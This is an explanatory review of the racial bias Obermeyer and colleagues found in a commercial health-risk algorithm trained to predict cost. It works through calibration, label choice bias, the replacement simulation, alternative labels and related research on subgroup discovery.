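Recent work also tries to supply better groups when hospitals lack the records. CAPRA, the trait-estimating system in *Beyond Metadata*, needs only a few records to correct its estimates. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having records for 2% to 5% of the images. Accuracy on the worst group of retinal photographs was 70% with CAPRA's groups, compared with 52% for a version of group DRO that used groups discovered from the images. On CheXpert, it was 61% compared with 48%. However, balanced accuracy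 for all patients fell in four of the 15 comparisons across five training methods and three datasets.

Masroor and colleagues form cohorts from the appearance of images, which requires no records, but the cohorts depend on the network that supplies the features. The same collection of skin images split into five, six, seven or ten cohorts, depending on which of four networks was used. A technical choice with no medical meaning can therefore affect which cohort a patient is placed in and how much protection the patient gets in training.

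### Rare groups

No existing method guarantees that it will find every group a model fails on, or that training will fix the failures it finds. Sohoni and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a version of GEORGE approaches the best possible result on the subclass where the model does worst. But the proof requires each subclass to form a distinct bell-shaped cluster in the right feature space. Real diseases may not form such clusters, and developers don't have enough data on rare subclasses. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers "a false sense of security".

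Small groups are also the hardest to protect in training. The smallest group in Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs had only 56 training images. Even with the stronger penalty against overfitting, the network was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on new images from this group than on the group's training images, compared with a difference of 1 point for the largest group. CAPRA's measure of worst-group performance leaves out very small groups because their results are too unstable.

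Searching through more groups doesn't solve this, because each additional test raises the chance of a false discovery. With 15 independent groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false discovery is 54%, so careful researchers require stronger evidence for each group. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases overall but only six of the ten cases of a rare, dangerous subclass. If the model were just as good on the subclass, a result that poor would happen about 1.3% of the time. Correcting for 15 groups lowers the threshold to about 0.3%, so the researchers would not report a difference. A radiologist who had named that subclass in advance could test it by itself, and would know to collect more than ten cases.

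## How was racial bias found in the health-risk algorithm?

The hospital had recorded its patients' race, so Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan did not have to discover a hidden group when they examined the commercial risk score. They needed a dataset containing both the scores and the same patients' later health, which outside researchers can rarely get for a commercial product.

### The program and its two thresholds

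Care management programs cost too much to offer everyone. People with both diabetes and heart disease are at the hospital a lot, so a program might give them a nurse who can tell them whether they need to come in, Mullainathan said in an interview with Chakradhar (2019) in *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

Health systems cannot directly measure who would gain the most from the program, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. If they assume that the neediest patients benefit most, choosing patients becomes a pure prediction problem (Autor, 2025, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*).

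The hospital in the study ranked its patients by score and automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrollment. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who received information from each patient's records and decided whether the program would help. In *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, a Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer says the hospital ran the algorithm three times a year and never considered the patients at the bottom of the list. Out of every 1,000 patients, about 30 were identified automatically, 420 depended on a doctor's decision, and 550 were not considered.

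Patients who qualified automatically were not guaranteed a place in the program. About 3% of patients were above the top threshold, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 1.3% of the yearly records in their sample were for someone enrolled. Who could join also depended on administrative factors, such as whether the patient lived in a nursing home or had been insured without a break.

Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer later gave the Commonwealth Fund lower figures, 70 million for this product and 150 million for the family of algorithms that work the same way. These figures count people whose records went through such an algorithm. Nobody has counted the people who missed out on help because of it, but their number would be far smaller.

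### What the researchers could see

Most earlier studies of bias in commercial algorithms had relied on the algorithms' outputs. A researcher could, for example, search the web for distinctively Black names and count how often ads for arrest records appeared. This can establish that a disparity exists, but without the training data and the training target, the researcher can only guess at the cause.

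Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the insurance claims that went into the algorithm, the scores that came out, the label it was trained to predict, and the patients' later costs and health. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, a journal-club post named after the *Science* paper, Shin (2024) attributes this access mainly to Obermeyer's job at the hospital. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and they took no money from the company.

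The researchers needed only each patient's score, race and later health to find the disparity. The label and the claims data allowed them to explain it. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) argues that buyers and regulators can therefore evaluate an algorithm from its predictions alone, without learning the manufacturer's trade secrets. They would still need health records for the people it scored, which Obermeyer acknowledges are hard to get.

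The sample came from one large academic hospital, which the paper does not name. It covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance was under risk-based contracts, which generally make a health system bear some of the cost if its patients' care is more expensive than expected. There were 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. Many appeared in more than one year, so the analysis used 100,009 patient-years, each covering one patient for one calendar year. Commercial plans made up 71% of the insurance, and the rest was Medicare, the public program mainly for people over 65.

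The researchers took race from hospital records, which relied on patients' own reports. They counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also named another group, and as White only if they named no other race or ethnicity. This gave a clear comparison between two groups, but the study could not separately examine people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

Even the simple averages suggest bias. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for White patients, although the Black patients were almost three years younger on average. Yet the two groups had nearly the same average risk score, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients.

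The patient records are confidential, so the researchers published their code with a dataset of artificial patients that follows similar patterns to the real data. In Middlebury's *Replication Study* (2024), a college assignment, students use this dataset to redraw the paper's main graphs. Such an exercise can expose calculation errors, but it is not independent evidence of bias, because the artificial patients are modelled on the real ones.

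### Comparing health at the same score

The central test is calibration across groups, which here means that Black and White patients with the same risk score (R) should have the same average health (H):

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

H described the patient's health in the year after the claims used to calculate the score. The researchers measured it mainly by counting the patient's active chronic conditions from diagnoses in the hospital's electronic health records.

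They sorted the patient-years into percentiles by score and, within each percentile, averaged the number of conditions separately for Black and White patients. They also accounted for patients who appeared in several years, since three records of one patient are weaker evidence than one record each from three patients.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26% (p < 0.001). That percentile contains only about 1,000 patient-years, probably fewer than 200 of them from Black patients. However, the gap appeared across the range of scores, so the finding doesn't depend on this comparison alone.

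The program itself could have made enrolled patients healthier. Their health during the year would then partly reflect the extra care and be a poor check on the original prediction. The researchers tested this in several experiments and ruled out a large effect. The program also enrolled few patients, so it is unlikely to explain a gap that extends far below the top threshold.

### Blood pressure and laboratory results

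A count of conditions treats mild and severe diabetes alike, and it includes only what a doctor has diagnosed. The researchers therefore compared measurements of how severe the most common illnesses were. These are the averages for the whole sample, before any matching by score:

| Measurement | What it indicates | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | High blood pressure | 126.6 | 130.3 |
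| HbA1c (%) | Blood sugar over recent months; higher means worse-controlled diabetes | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | Kidney function; higher usually means worse | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Hematocrit (%) | Share of red cells in the blood; low values indicate anemia | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| LDL cholesterol (mg/dl) | "Bad" cholesterol | 103.4 | 103.0 |

Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same risk score. The difference was 5.7 mmHg for systolic blood pressure and 0.6 percentage points for HbA1c. The researchers used clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients to estimate that differences this large correspond to differences in the death rate of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c. They did not count deaths among the hospital's own patients.

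The cholesterol result looks the weakest. The two groups had almost identical average LDL and average scores, so any difference between patients with equal scores was probably small. The other four measurements differed in the expected direction even before matching patients by score.

The HbA1c averages describe only patients who were tested. The comparison would exaggerate the difference if doctors tested Black patients only when they were visibly ill, and understate it if many Black patients with severe diabetes were never tested. Still, a laboratory result does not depend on which diagnosis a doctor wrote down, and it would be an odd coincidence if the diagnoses and the laboratory results were misleading in the same direction.

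### The replacement simulation

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places in the program went to the wrong people, since a difference of one chronic condition does not show this. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the next two patients to be swapped were equally healthy.

Nine invented patients are enough to show how this works. The program has five places, which go to the five highest scores.

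| Patient | Score (percentile) | Chronic conditions | Selected by score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 1 | 99.8 | 6 | yes |
| White 2 | 99.1 | 1 | yes |
| Black 1 | 98.6 | 5 | yes |
| White 3 | 98.0 | 4 | yes |
| White 4 | 97.3 | 3 | yes |
| Black 2 | 96.5 | 2 | no |
| White 5 | 95.9 | 7 | no |
| Black 3 | 94.2 | 5 | no |
| Black 4 | 90.7 | 1 | no |

Shin found the paper's description of the procedure hard to follow and translated the researchers' code from R into Python. In that version, the program goes through the Black patients below the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, and compares each one with the healthiest White patient still selected:

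1. Black 2 has two conditions and White 2 has one, so Black 2 takes the place.
2. The healthiest White patient left is White 4, with three conditions. Black 3 has five and takes the place.
3. The healthiest White patient left is now White 3, with four conditions. Black 4 has only one, so nothing changes, and there are no more Black patients to consider.

The Black share of the five places has risen from 20% to 60%.

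The procedure raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5% when applied to the real patients with the 97th percentile as the threshold. This meant replacing 35% of the White patients above the threshold. The procedure also raised the Black share at every other threshold above the 50th percentile, so it would also have changed which patients the hospital referred to their doctors.

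The study's most quoted number, a 46.5% Black share of selected patients, is easy to misread. It comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation reassigns places until the Black and White patients at the cutoff are equally ill. The models that the researchers trained to predict illness selected a much lower Black share. The simulation also uses each patient's actual health during the year, which no one could have known when the hospital was choosing patients.

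The exchanges only move Black patients up, so 46.5% is not the Black share of the hospital's sickest patients, although Chakradhar describes it in roughly that way. White 5 is the sickest of the nine invented patients but never gets a place. If the five places went to the five sickest people, they would go to White 5, White 1, Black 1, Black 3 and White 3, and the Black share would be 40%.

The order of the exchanges also matters. If the program started with the sickest Black patient, Black 3 would replace White 2, and then Black 2, with two conditions, would fail to replace White 4, who has three. The Black share would stop at 40% instead of 60%. When the program went in order of score, Black 2 got a place and White 4, who is sicker, lost one. If the researchers' original code uses the order in Shin's translation, some of the rise to 46.5% may come from exchanges like these. Anyone could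 roughly estimate how much by running both versions on the synthetic data.

So the simulation is best taken as a sign that the disparity was large enough to change who got help, though the exact amount is quite uncertain. The comparison of 4.8 conditions with 3.8 is firmer because it doesn't depend on these choices.

### Why the researchers chose calibration

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for algorithms. Wood's *Fairness Review*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, lists five, including calibration. Four apply fairly directly to the risk score. The fifth, individual fairness, requires that similar patients receive similar scores, so someone first has to decide what makes two patients similar.

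| Measure | Question about the risk score | Answer at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving race out | Does the algorithm receive the patient's race? | No |
| Statistical parity | Is the same share of each group above the threshold? | No, about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients |
| Balance | Do equally sick patients get the same score on average? | No, Black patients rank lower |
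| Calibration for health | Are patients with the same score equally sick on average? | No, Black patients are sicker |

About 3,000 patient-years were above the 97th percentile, and 17.7% of them belonged to Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample. Based on the published figures, Black patients were 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify automatically. An auditor who checked only for statistical parity, by comparing selection rates, might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

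Black patients had 1.6 times as many chronic conditions on average, but that ratio isn't enough to judge whether the top threshold selected patients in proportion to their needs. The threshold is meant to pick out the few patients with the most complex needs, and a difference in averages can be much larger at the extremes. Diabetes with complications, for example, was 3.5 times as common among Black patients (7% compared with 2%), and kidney failure was more than twice as common.

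This also explains why the direction of the bias surprised Mullainathan. If American health care serves Black patients badly, they should be sicker, and an algorithm meant to identify sick people should flag them more often. The algorithm did flag them more often, but not by enough to match the difference in illness.

Balance is harder to dismiss, because it also compares scores with health. The difference is that it starts from patients who are equally sick and compares their scores, while calibration starts from equal scores and compares sickness. These sound interchangeable, but a score can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose patients with two conditions score either 2 or 3, with equal chances, and patients with four conditions score either 3 or 4. The rule is the same for everybody, so the score is perfectly balanced. Now apply it to two groups of 100 people:

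| | Two conditions | Four conditions | Average conditions among those who score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier group | 80 people | 20 people | (40 × 2 + 10 × 4) ÷ 50 = 2.4 |
| Sicker group | 50 people | 50 people | (25 × 2 + 25 × 4) ÷ 50 = 3.0 |

Among people with a score of 3, those in the sicker group have more conditions, even though equally sick people score alike in both groups. In 2016, Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved more generally that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, no score can be both calibrated and balanced unless its predictions are perfect. A researcher therefore has to decide which property matters more.

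Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration because it was closest to how the hospital used the score. When the hospital filled the program, it knew patients' scores but not how sick they would be in the coming year, and it treated everyone with the same score the same way. If Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, then healthier White patients were getting the same access to help, and some were getting it ahead of Black patients who needed it more.

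The invented example raises a difficulty for the study, though. Black patients at the hospital were sicker on average, so an imprecise score could have left some gap in health between Black and White patients with equal scores, even if it had treated equally sick patients alike. Imprecision can't be the full explanation, because Mullainathan told Chakradhar that similarly sick Black patients ranked much lower than White ones, which an evenly imprecise score would not produce. Sicker patients are disadvantaged either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better input data would make a score more precise, while a score that consistently ranks one group too low may need a different label.

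Calibration also depends on which outcome the researcher checks. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024), a review article, divides fairness concerns into four kinds: whether an algorithm uses race, whether it selects groups at different rates, whether its error rates differ between groups, and whether the variable it predicts is itself biased. The health-risk algorithm had the fourth problem. It predicted the next year's costs, and its scores were well calibrated to those costs for both groups. The disparity appeared only when the researchers used health as the outcome.

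## Why did an accurate prediction of cost disadvantage Black patients?

The risk score did what its developers had trained it to do. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with what each patient's care cost in the year that the algorithm was predicting. Black and White patients with the same score cost about the same:

| Patients | White: average cost | Black: average cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
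| At the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 | 3% |
| In the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 | 4% |

The industry usually tests these algorithms by comparing predicted costs with actual costs. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, used this test when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one. Even developers or buyers who split the cost results by race would have found that the algorithm only slightly underestimated Black patients' costs. With the chest X-rays, by contrast, labelling the drains and splitting the results was enough to reveal the failure.

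The cost figures are further evidence that imprecise forecasts were not the main reason for the gap in health. If they had been, Black patients, who were sicker, would have cost noticeably more than their scores implied. They cost only 3% or 4% more, far less than the 26% difference in chronic conditions at the 97th percentile.

### Spending on equally sick patients

Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. So differences in which illnesses people had account for roughly a third of the $1,801 gap. High blood pressure and obesity, for example, were much more common among the Black patients, and cancer was slightly less common. Neither comparison accounts for how severe each illness was. Since the laboratory results suggest that Black patients'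 diabetes and kidney disease were worse on average, the cost gap between equally sick Black and White patients may be larger than $1,144.

Yet the average Black patient cost more than the average White patient, $8,442 compared with $7,540. Both facts can be true because Black patients had more illnesses, with an average of 1.90 chronic conditions compared with 1.20. If each additional condition adds about $3,860 to a patient's costs, the figures fit together:

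0.70 × $3,860 − $1,801 ≈ $900

The first term is the cost of the extra illness, and the second is the lower spending at any given level of illness. The $3,860 is the value that makes the result match the actual difference of $902, assuming every condition costs the same, but it is a believable amount for patients who cost an average of $7,540 and have an average of 1.2 conditions.

The two groups also received different kinds of care:

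| Average per patient per year | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Hospital stays | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Black patients had more illnesses but 13% fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that their costs were lower for specialists and planned hospital care, such as surgery, but higher for emergencies and dialysis for kidney failure. Some of the money spent on Black patients may therefore have paid for crises that earlier care could have prevented. A patient with poorly treated diabetes can cost little for years and then a great deal once dialysis starts, when a program meant to prevent complications can do less to help.

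### Four conditions or five

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. Suppose also that an algorithm predicts everyone's costs perfectly.

| Chronic conditions | Forecast for a White patient | Forecast for a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

A program that accepts everyone with a forecast of at least $8,000 will accept a White patient with four conditions but turn away an equally sick Black patient, whose forecast is $6,400. A Black patient would need five conditions to be accepted. Every forecast in the table is correct, so improving accuracy would not change who is accepted.

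The same relationship holds for any score, when we take averages over the patients who receive it:

average number of conditions = average cost ÷ average spending per condition

If two groups with the same score have the same average cost, the group with less spending per condition must have more conditions. In the example, an average cost of $8,000 corresponds to four conditions at $2,000 each or five at $1,600 each. At the hospital, Black patients near the top of the ranking cost about 4% more than White patients and had about 26% more conditions. That implies about 17% less spending per condition (1.04 ÷ 1.26 = 0.83), though the cost figure covers the top 5% of scores and the conditions figure covers only the 97th percentile.

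The conclusion that Black patients were needier at the same score requires three things. First, the score must match costs about equally well in both groups, as this one did. Second, among patients with that score, spending per condition must be lower for Black patients. Third, a condition must represent about as much need in one group as in the other. If Black patients' illnesses were more severe, this last assumption would understate their need.

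The second requirement differs from the $1,801 gap, which compares equally sick patients instead of patients with equal scores. The two comparisons agree in the invented example because cost depends only on race and the number of conditions, but real costs vary a lot among equally sick people. If Black patients had been much healthier than White patients overall, more of the Black patients with high forecasts would have had few conditions and unusually expensive care, which could have cancelled the difference in health at each score. At this hospital Black patients were sicker overall, which may have widened that difference instead.

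Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". "Necessarily" is a little too strong as a general rule, because the claim depends on the second requirement. The conclusion is sound for this hospital because the researchers measured both costs and illness at equal scores.

### Label choice bias

Cost was a proxy for need, and a proxy can be wrong in ways that do little harm. If each condition led to $1,600 of care for every patient when it warranted $2,000, cost would understate need but still rank patients correctly. If spending varied at random, the ranking would be less precise, but equally sick Black and White patients would still get the same forecast on average. A proxy creates a disparity, called label choice bias, when it understates need by different amounts in different groups.

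Obermeyer and colleagues define it as the difference between an ideal prediction, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of an algorithm trained on a recorded label. Since the ideal is out of reach, they test for it by comparing two labels. They train one algorithm on each, giving scores R and R′, and take a high-risk group of about the same size from each. If the choice of label makes no difference to the racial mix, then:

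P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

Here t is the threshold and P is the share of the selected patients who are Black. A difference shows that the choice of label matters, but deciding which label is closer to need still requires an argument on medical grounds.

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that this kind of bias differs from the others researchers have described and is harder to detect. To find it, an auditor needs a second measurement of what the buyer really wants, such as the health records in this study.

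### Leaving race out

Because the algorithm did not use race, Black and White patients with identical medical histories got identical scores, as Autor points out. But the histories came from insurance claims, which record the care that people received. A patient who never saw a specialist has no claims from one, and may have no diagnosis either. A sicker patient who got less care can therefore have the same claims as a healthier one.

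The algorithm was trained to predict next year's spending, and this label was also lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. This could affect the scores even if the algorithm never inferred anyone's race, because it only had to learn that people with few past appointments and procedures tend to cost less in future, which is true.

Adding race would not have solved the problem either. At most, it could have removed the remaining 3% or 4% difference in cost calibration. Whether adding race improves a model depends on the label, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found when predicting diabetes. They first trained models on a sound label, which counted anyone who had a doctor's diagnosis or a positive blood test. Without race and ethnicity as inputs, the model underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. For example,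 among Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15%, the true rate was close to 2%. The researchers set the threshold for screening at 1.5%, so some people would have missed a useful test because of this error.

Including race and ethnicity corrected those errors, but it could not fix the model trained only on doctors' diagnoses, because that model's label was itself wrong.

### Why is less spent on Black patients?

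The 2019 study measured the spending gap but did not test what caused it. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on earlier research to suggest two main explanations, the effects of poverty and the effects of race itself.

Every patient in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Poorer patients can still find it harder to get care if they live far from a clinic, have no car, can't leave work or children, or don't know that a symptom needs attention. To the extent that Black patients were poorer, these barriers would lower their spending. The high number of emergency visits and low number of outpatient visits fit this explanation, but they would also fit if patients distrusted their doctors or doctors referred them to specialists less often. The $1,801 and $1,144 figures are adjusted for illness but not income, so they can't be used to separate the effects of poverty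 and race.

Race could also affect care directly. Psychologists have found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, including their intelligence and pain tolerance. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less, and some trace this to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama. These findings make lower spending on Black patients plausible, but they do not show how much of the spending gap is due to doctors' perceptions or patients' trust.

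The strongest evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite is the randomised trial in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019). The researchers recruited Black men from barbershops and flea markets in and around Oakland, California, and offered them a free health check. At the clinic, a computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black and eight White or Asian American. In total, 637 men completed the study.

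Each man first saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet and chose which tests he wanted. At this stage the doctor's race made no significant difference to these choices. He then met the doctor, who encouraged him to have all the tests, and he could change his mind.

| Test | Had it with a non-Black doctor | Increase with a Black doctor (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72% | 11 | 0.25 |
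| Body-mass index | 60% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Diabetes | 42% | 20 | 0.04 |
| Cholesterol | 36% | 26 | 0.02 |

With only 14 doctors, a few unusually persuasive ones could produce a difference by chance. The p-values account for this by comparing the observed difference with those from all 3,003 ways to pick six doctors out of 14. Each p-value is the share of those ways that would give a larger difference. By this strict standard, the evidence is good for the two tests that needed a blood sample and weak for the other two. Black doctors also persuaded more men to have a flu shot, by 10 percentage points (p = 0.05).

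Alsan and colleagues think better communication is the most likely reason. Men with Black doctors were about 10 percentage points more likely to bring up other health problems, although that estimate is imprecise. The researchers found no evidence that patients or doctors were discriminating. The photographs didn't affect the men's choices, and the men rated both groups of doctors equally highly. But the doctors knew the study aimed to improve care for Black men and may have behaved better than usual, so the trial is weak evidence about discrimination in ordinary clinics.

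The Oakland trial is also indirect evidence about the spending gap. It measured whether men accepted cheap preventive tests, while the hospital study measured the total cost of treating people who mostly had diagnoses already. Such tests can change a patient's costs by hundreds of dollars only through the treatment that follows. The men in the trial were often unemployed and had no regular doctor, unlike the hospital's insured primary care patients.

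The wider evidence on matching patients and doctors by race has been mixed. Alsan and colleagues cite a 2009 review of 30 observational studies that found the evidence inconclusive. A more recent report, *Ending Unequal Treatment*, found that patients from racial and ethnic minorities generally have better health outcomes with clinicians of the same background, according to *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard*.

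The size of the spending gap at this hospital is much better established than its causes. The score would have ranked patients the same way whatever the cause, because the algorithm used only the resulting bills. The causes matter more to a health system that wants to close the gap in care, since free transport would help with one but not another.

### When an extra input makes the score worse

Developers usually give a model all the data they have, assuming that useful inputs improve it and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this assumption can fail when the label is a biased proxy. When cost is used as a proxy for need, for example, an extra input can make a model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

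Suppose a group of patients have identical medical records. Half live near a hospital and half live far away. Those nearby use more care and are slightly healthier because they get treated earlier. In the table, need is the dollar value of the care a patient ought to receive.

| | Actual cost | Need | Forecast without distance | Forecast with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | $9,000 | $7,500 | $8,000 | $9,000 |
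| Far | $7,000 | $8,500 | $8,000 | $7,000 |

Without distance, the forecast misses cost by $1,000 and need by $500. Adding distance eliminates the cost error but triples the need error to $1,500. The new forecast also ranks the healthier patients above the sicker ones.

In the theorem, Y is the true target (need), Y′ is the proxy (cost), X is the information already in the model and Z is the extra input. The simple model predicts cost from X, and the complex model predicts cost from X and Z. The complex model's average squared error on need, minus the simple model's, is:

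G − 2K

G is the improvement in predicting cost, E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)], which is never negative. K is the average covariance between the complex model's forecast and true need among patients with the same X. It is positive if the forecast and need tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. If K is zero or negative, the extra input increases the error on need unless it leaves the forecasts unchanged. In the example, G is 1,000² = 1,000,000 and K is −500,000, so the squared error rises by 1,500² − 500² = 2,000,000.

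The rule is simpler for a single input when the forecast is linear in it. If, among patients with the same X, the input is correlated with cost and is either uncorrelated with need or correlated with it in the opposite direction, leaving the input out gives better predictions of need. By the formula, including the input can also worsen these predictions when both correlations have the same sign, if a change in the input goes with more than twice as large a change in cost as in need.

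Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how opposite correlations arise with arrests, a common proxy for crime. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. The same could happen with medical records. Of two patients with the same record of past care, the one who struggles to reach a doctor is probably sicker but will probably cost less.

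The researchers prove that extra information does no harm, and usually helps, when the proxy differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. The theorem therefore does not mean that small models are better in general. A developer can check an input's correlation with cost in the data, but checking its correlation with need requires either a direct measurement of need or an assumption about how the records were produced.

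Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the artificial patient data released with the 2019 study. They trained two models to predict the next year's medical costs. The complex model used 150 inputs covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, while the simple model used only the 128 about current health. For each model, the researchers filled an imaginary program with the patients it ranked highest and counted how many had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

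The simple model found more of these high-need patients at every program size tested, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The paper presents these results as curves and does not quantify the advantage. Both models predicted cost, so the improvement came entirely from removing inputs.

This is a good demonstration that extra data can hurt, but it doesn't identify which inputs were harmful, because the researchers removed 22 at once and their simple rule applies to only one at a time. Past costs are an obvious candidate, because they reflect earlier differences in access to care. Race is another. Black patients cost $1,144 less than White patients with the same conditions, although their test results don't suggest they were healthier, so a model that predicts cost from health and race could learn to rank them lower. The commercial algorithm left race out but kept past costs, and the test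 does not show how much removing those costs would have improved it.

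## Would predicting something other than cost have closed the gap?

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues improved a cost model by removing inputs, but it still predicted cost. A more direct remedy is to change the label. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this on the hospital's patients, where a health label nearly doubled the number of Black patients at the top of the ranking. They then worked with the manufacturer on a national dataset, where a label that combined health and cost removed most of the gap in health between Black and White patients with equal scores.

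### Three models, three labels

The researchers trained three models in the same way on a random two thirds of the hospital data and tested them on the remaining third. None of the models received the patient's race. The first predicted total cost in the coming year. The second predicted avoidable cost, defined as spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many of the patient's chronic conditions would be active that year.

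A developer could defend any of these labels. Health systems run care management programs partly to save money, which is a reason to predict total cost. But the programs mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost may be closer to what they can change. They prevent these crises by helping patients manage chronic illnesses, which is a reason to predict the number of those illnesses.

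For each model, the researchers took the 3% of patients with the highest predictions and calculated their share of the whole test group's costs and illness.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
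| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The test group contained about 33,000 patient-years, so the top 3% is roughly 1,000. Black patients would account for about 141 of those under the total-cost model and 267 under the chronic-conditions model. With groups this small, each percentage could be off by two or three points, but the 12.6-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

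Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. Based on averages for the whole sample, the patients picked by the total-cost model would cost about $42,000 a year each and have 4.5 chronic conditions, while those picked by the chronic-conditions model would cost about $31,000 and have 6.3. A health system looking for its most expensive patients would notice the difference, but one trying to prevent emergencies would not, because the two models captured almost the same share of avoidable costs (18.7% and 18.2%).

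The avoidable-cost model did better than the total-cost model on everything except total cost, and it raised the Black share by about half. This is probably because Black patients at this hospital got more emergency care and less outpatient care than White patients, so a label that counts only emergencies and hospital stays leaves out much of the spending that was lower for Black patients. But the label still measures care received, so a sick person who stays away from the hospital also has low avoidable costs.

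### Why 26.7% and not 46.5%?

The replacement simulation put the Black share of the top 3% at 46.5%, much higher than any of these models did. The simulation had the advantage of using each patient's actual health, which the models had to predict from the previous year's claims. It also moved only Black patients up, whereas the chronic-conditions model could move up sick White patients too.

The claims data also limit how much a new label can help. Suppose 100 patients have identical claims. The 80 White patients have an average of 2.0 chronic conditions, and the 20 Black patients, who have had less care for the same illnesses, have an average of 2.5. A model that doesn't use race must give all of them the same prediction, and the most accurate one is 2.1. That is 0.1 too high for the White patients and 0.4 too low for the Black patients. Changing the label from cost to health doesn't remove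 this error, because the inputs cause it. Adding race as an input might remove it, as it did for the diabetes models that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on a sound label.

The starting points also differ, with Black patients making up 17.7% of the commercial algorithm's top 3% and 14.1% of the top 3% under the researchers' total-cost model. Both predicted total cost, but the manufacturer trained its algorithm on national data, while the researchers trained theirs on this hospital's patients. The researchers' model could therefore better learn local spending patterns, including any that ranked Black patients lower. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the commercial score slightly underestimated Black patients' costs at the hospital, and correcting that error alone would have raised their share of the top 3%.

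The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is the fairest measure of the label's effect, because those two models differed only in their labels. A hospital that replaced the commercial score with the chronic-conditions model would see a smaller rise, from 17.7% to 26.7%.

### Did doctors correct the score?

Because doctors helped decide who joined the program, they could notice Black patients who were sicker than their scores suggested.

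Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those chosen by four simulated methods of filling the same number of places. Two methods kept the number of patients enrolled from each percentile of the commercial score and changed only who was chosen within it. The other two ignored the commercial score and took the patients whom the researchers' own models ranked highest.

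| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile of the score | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

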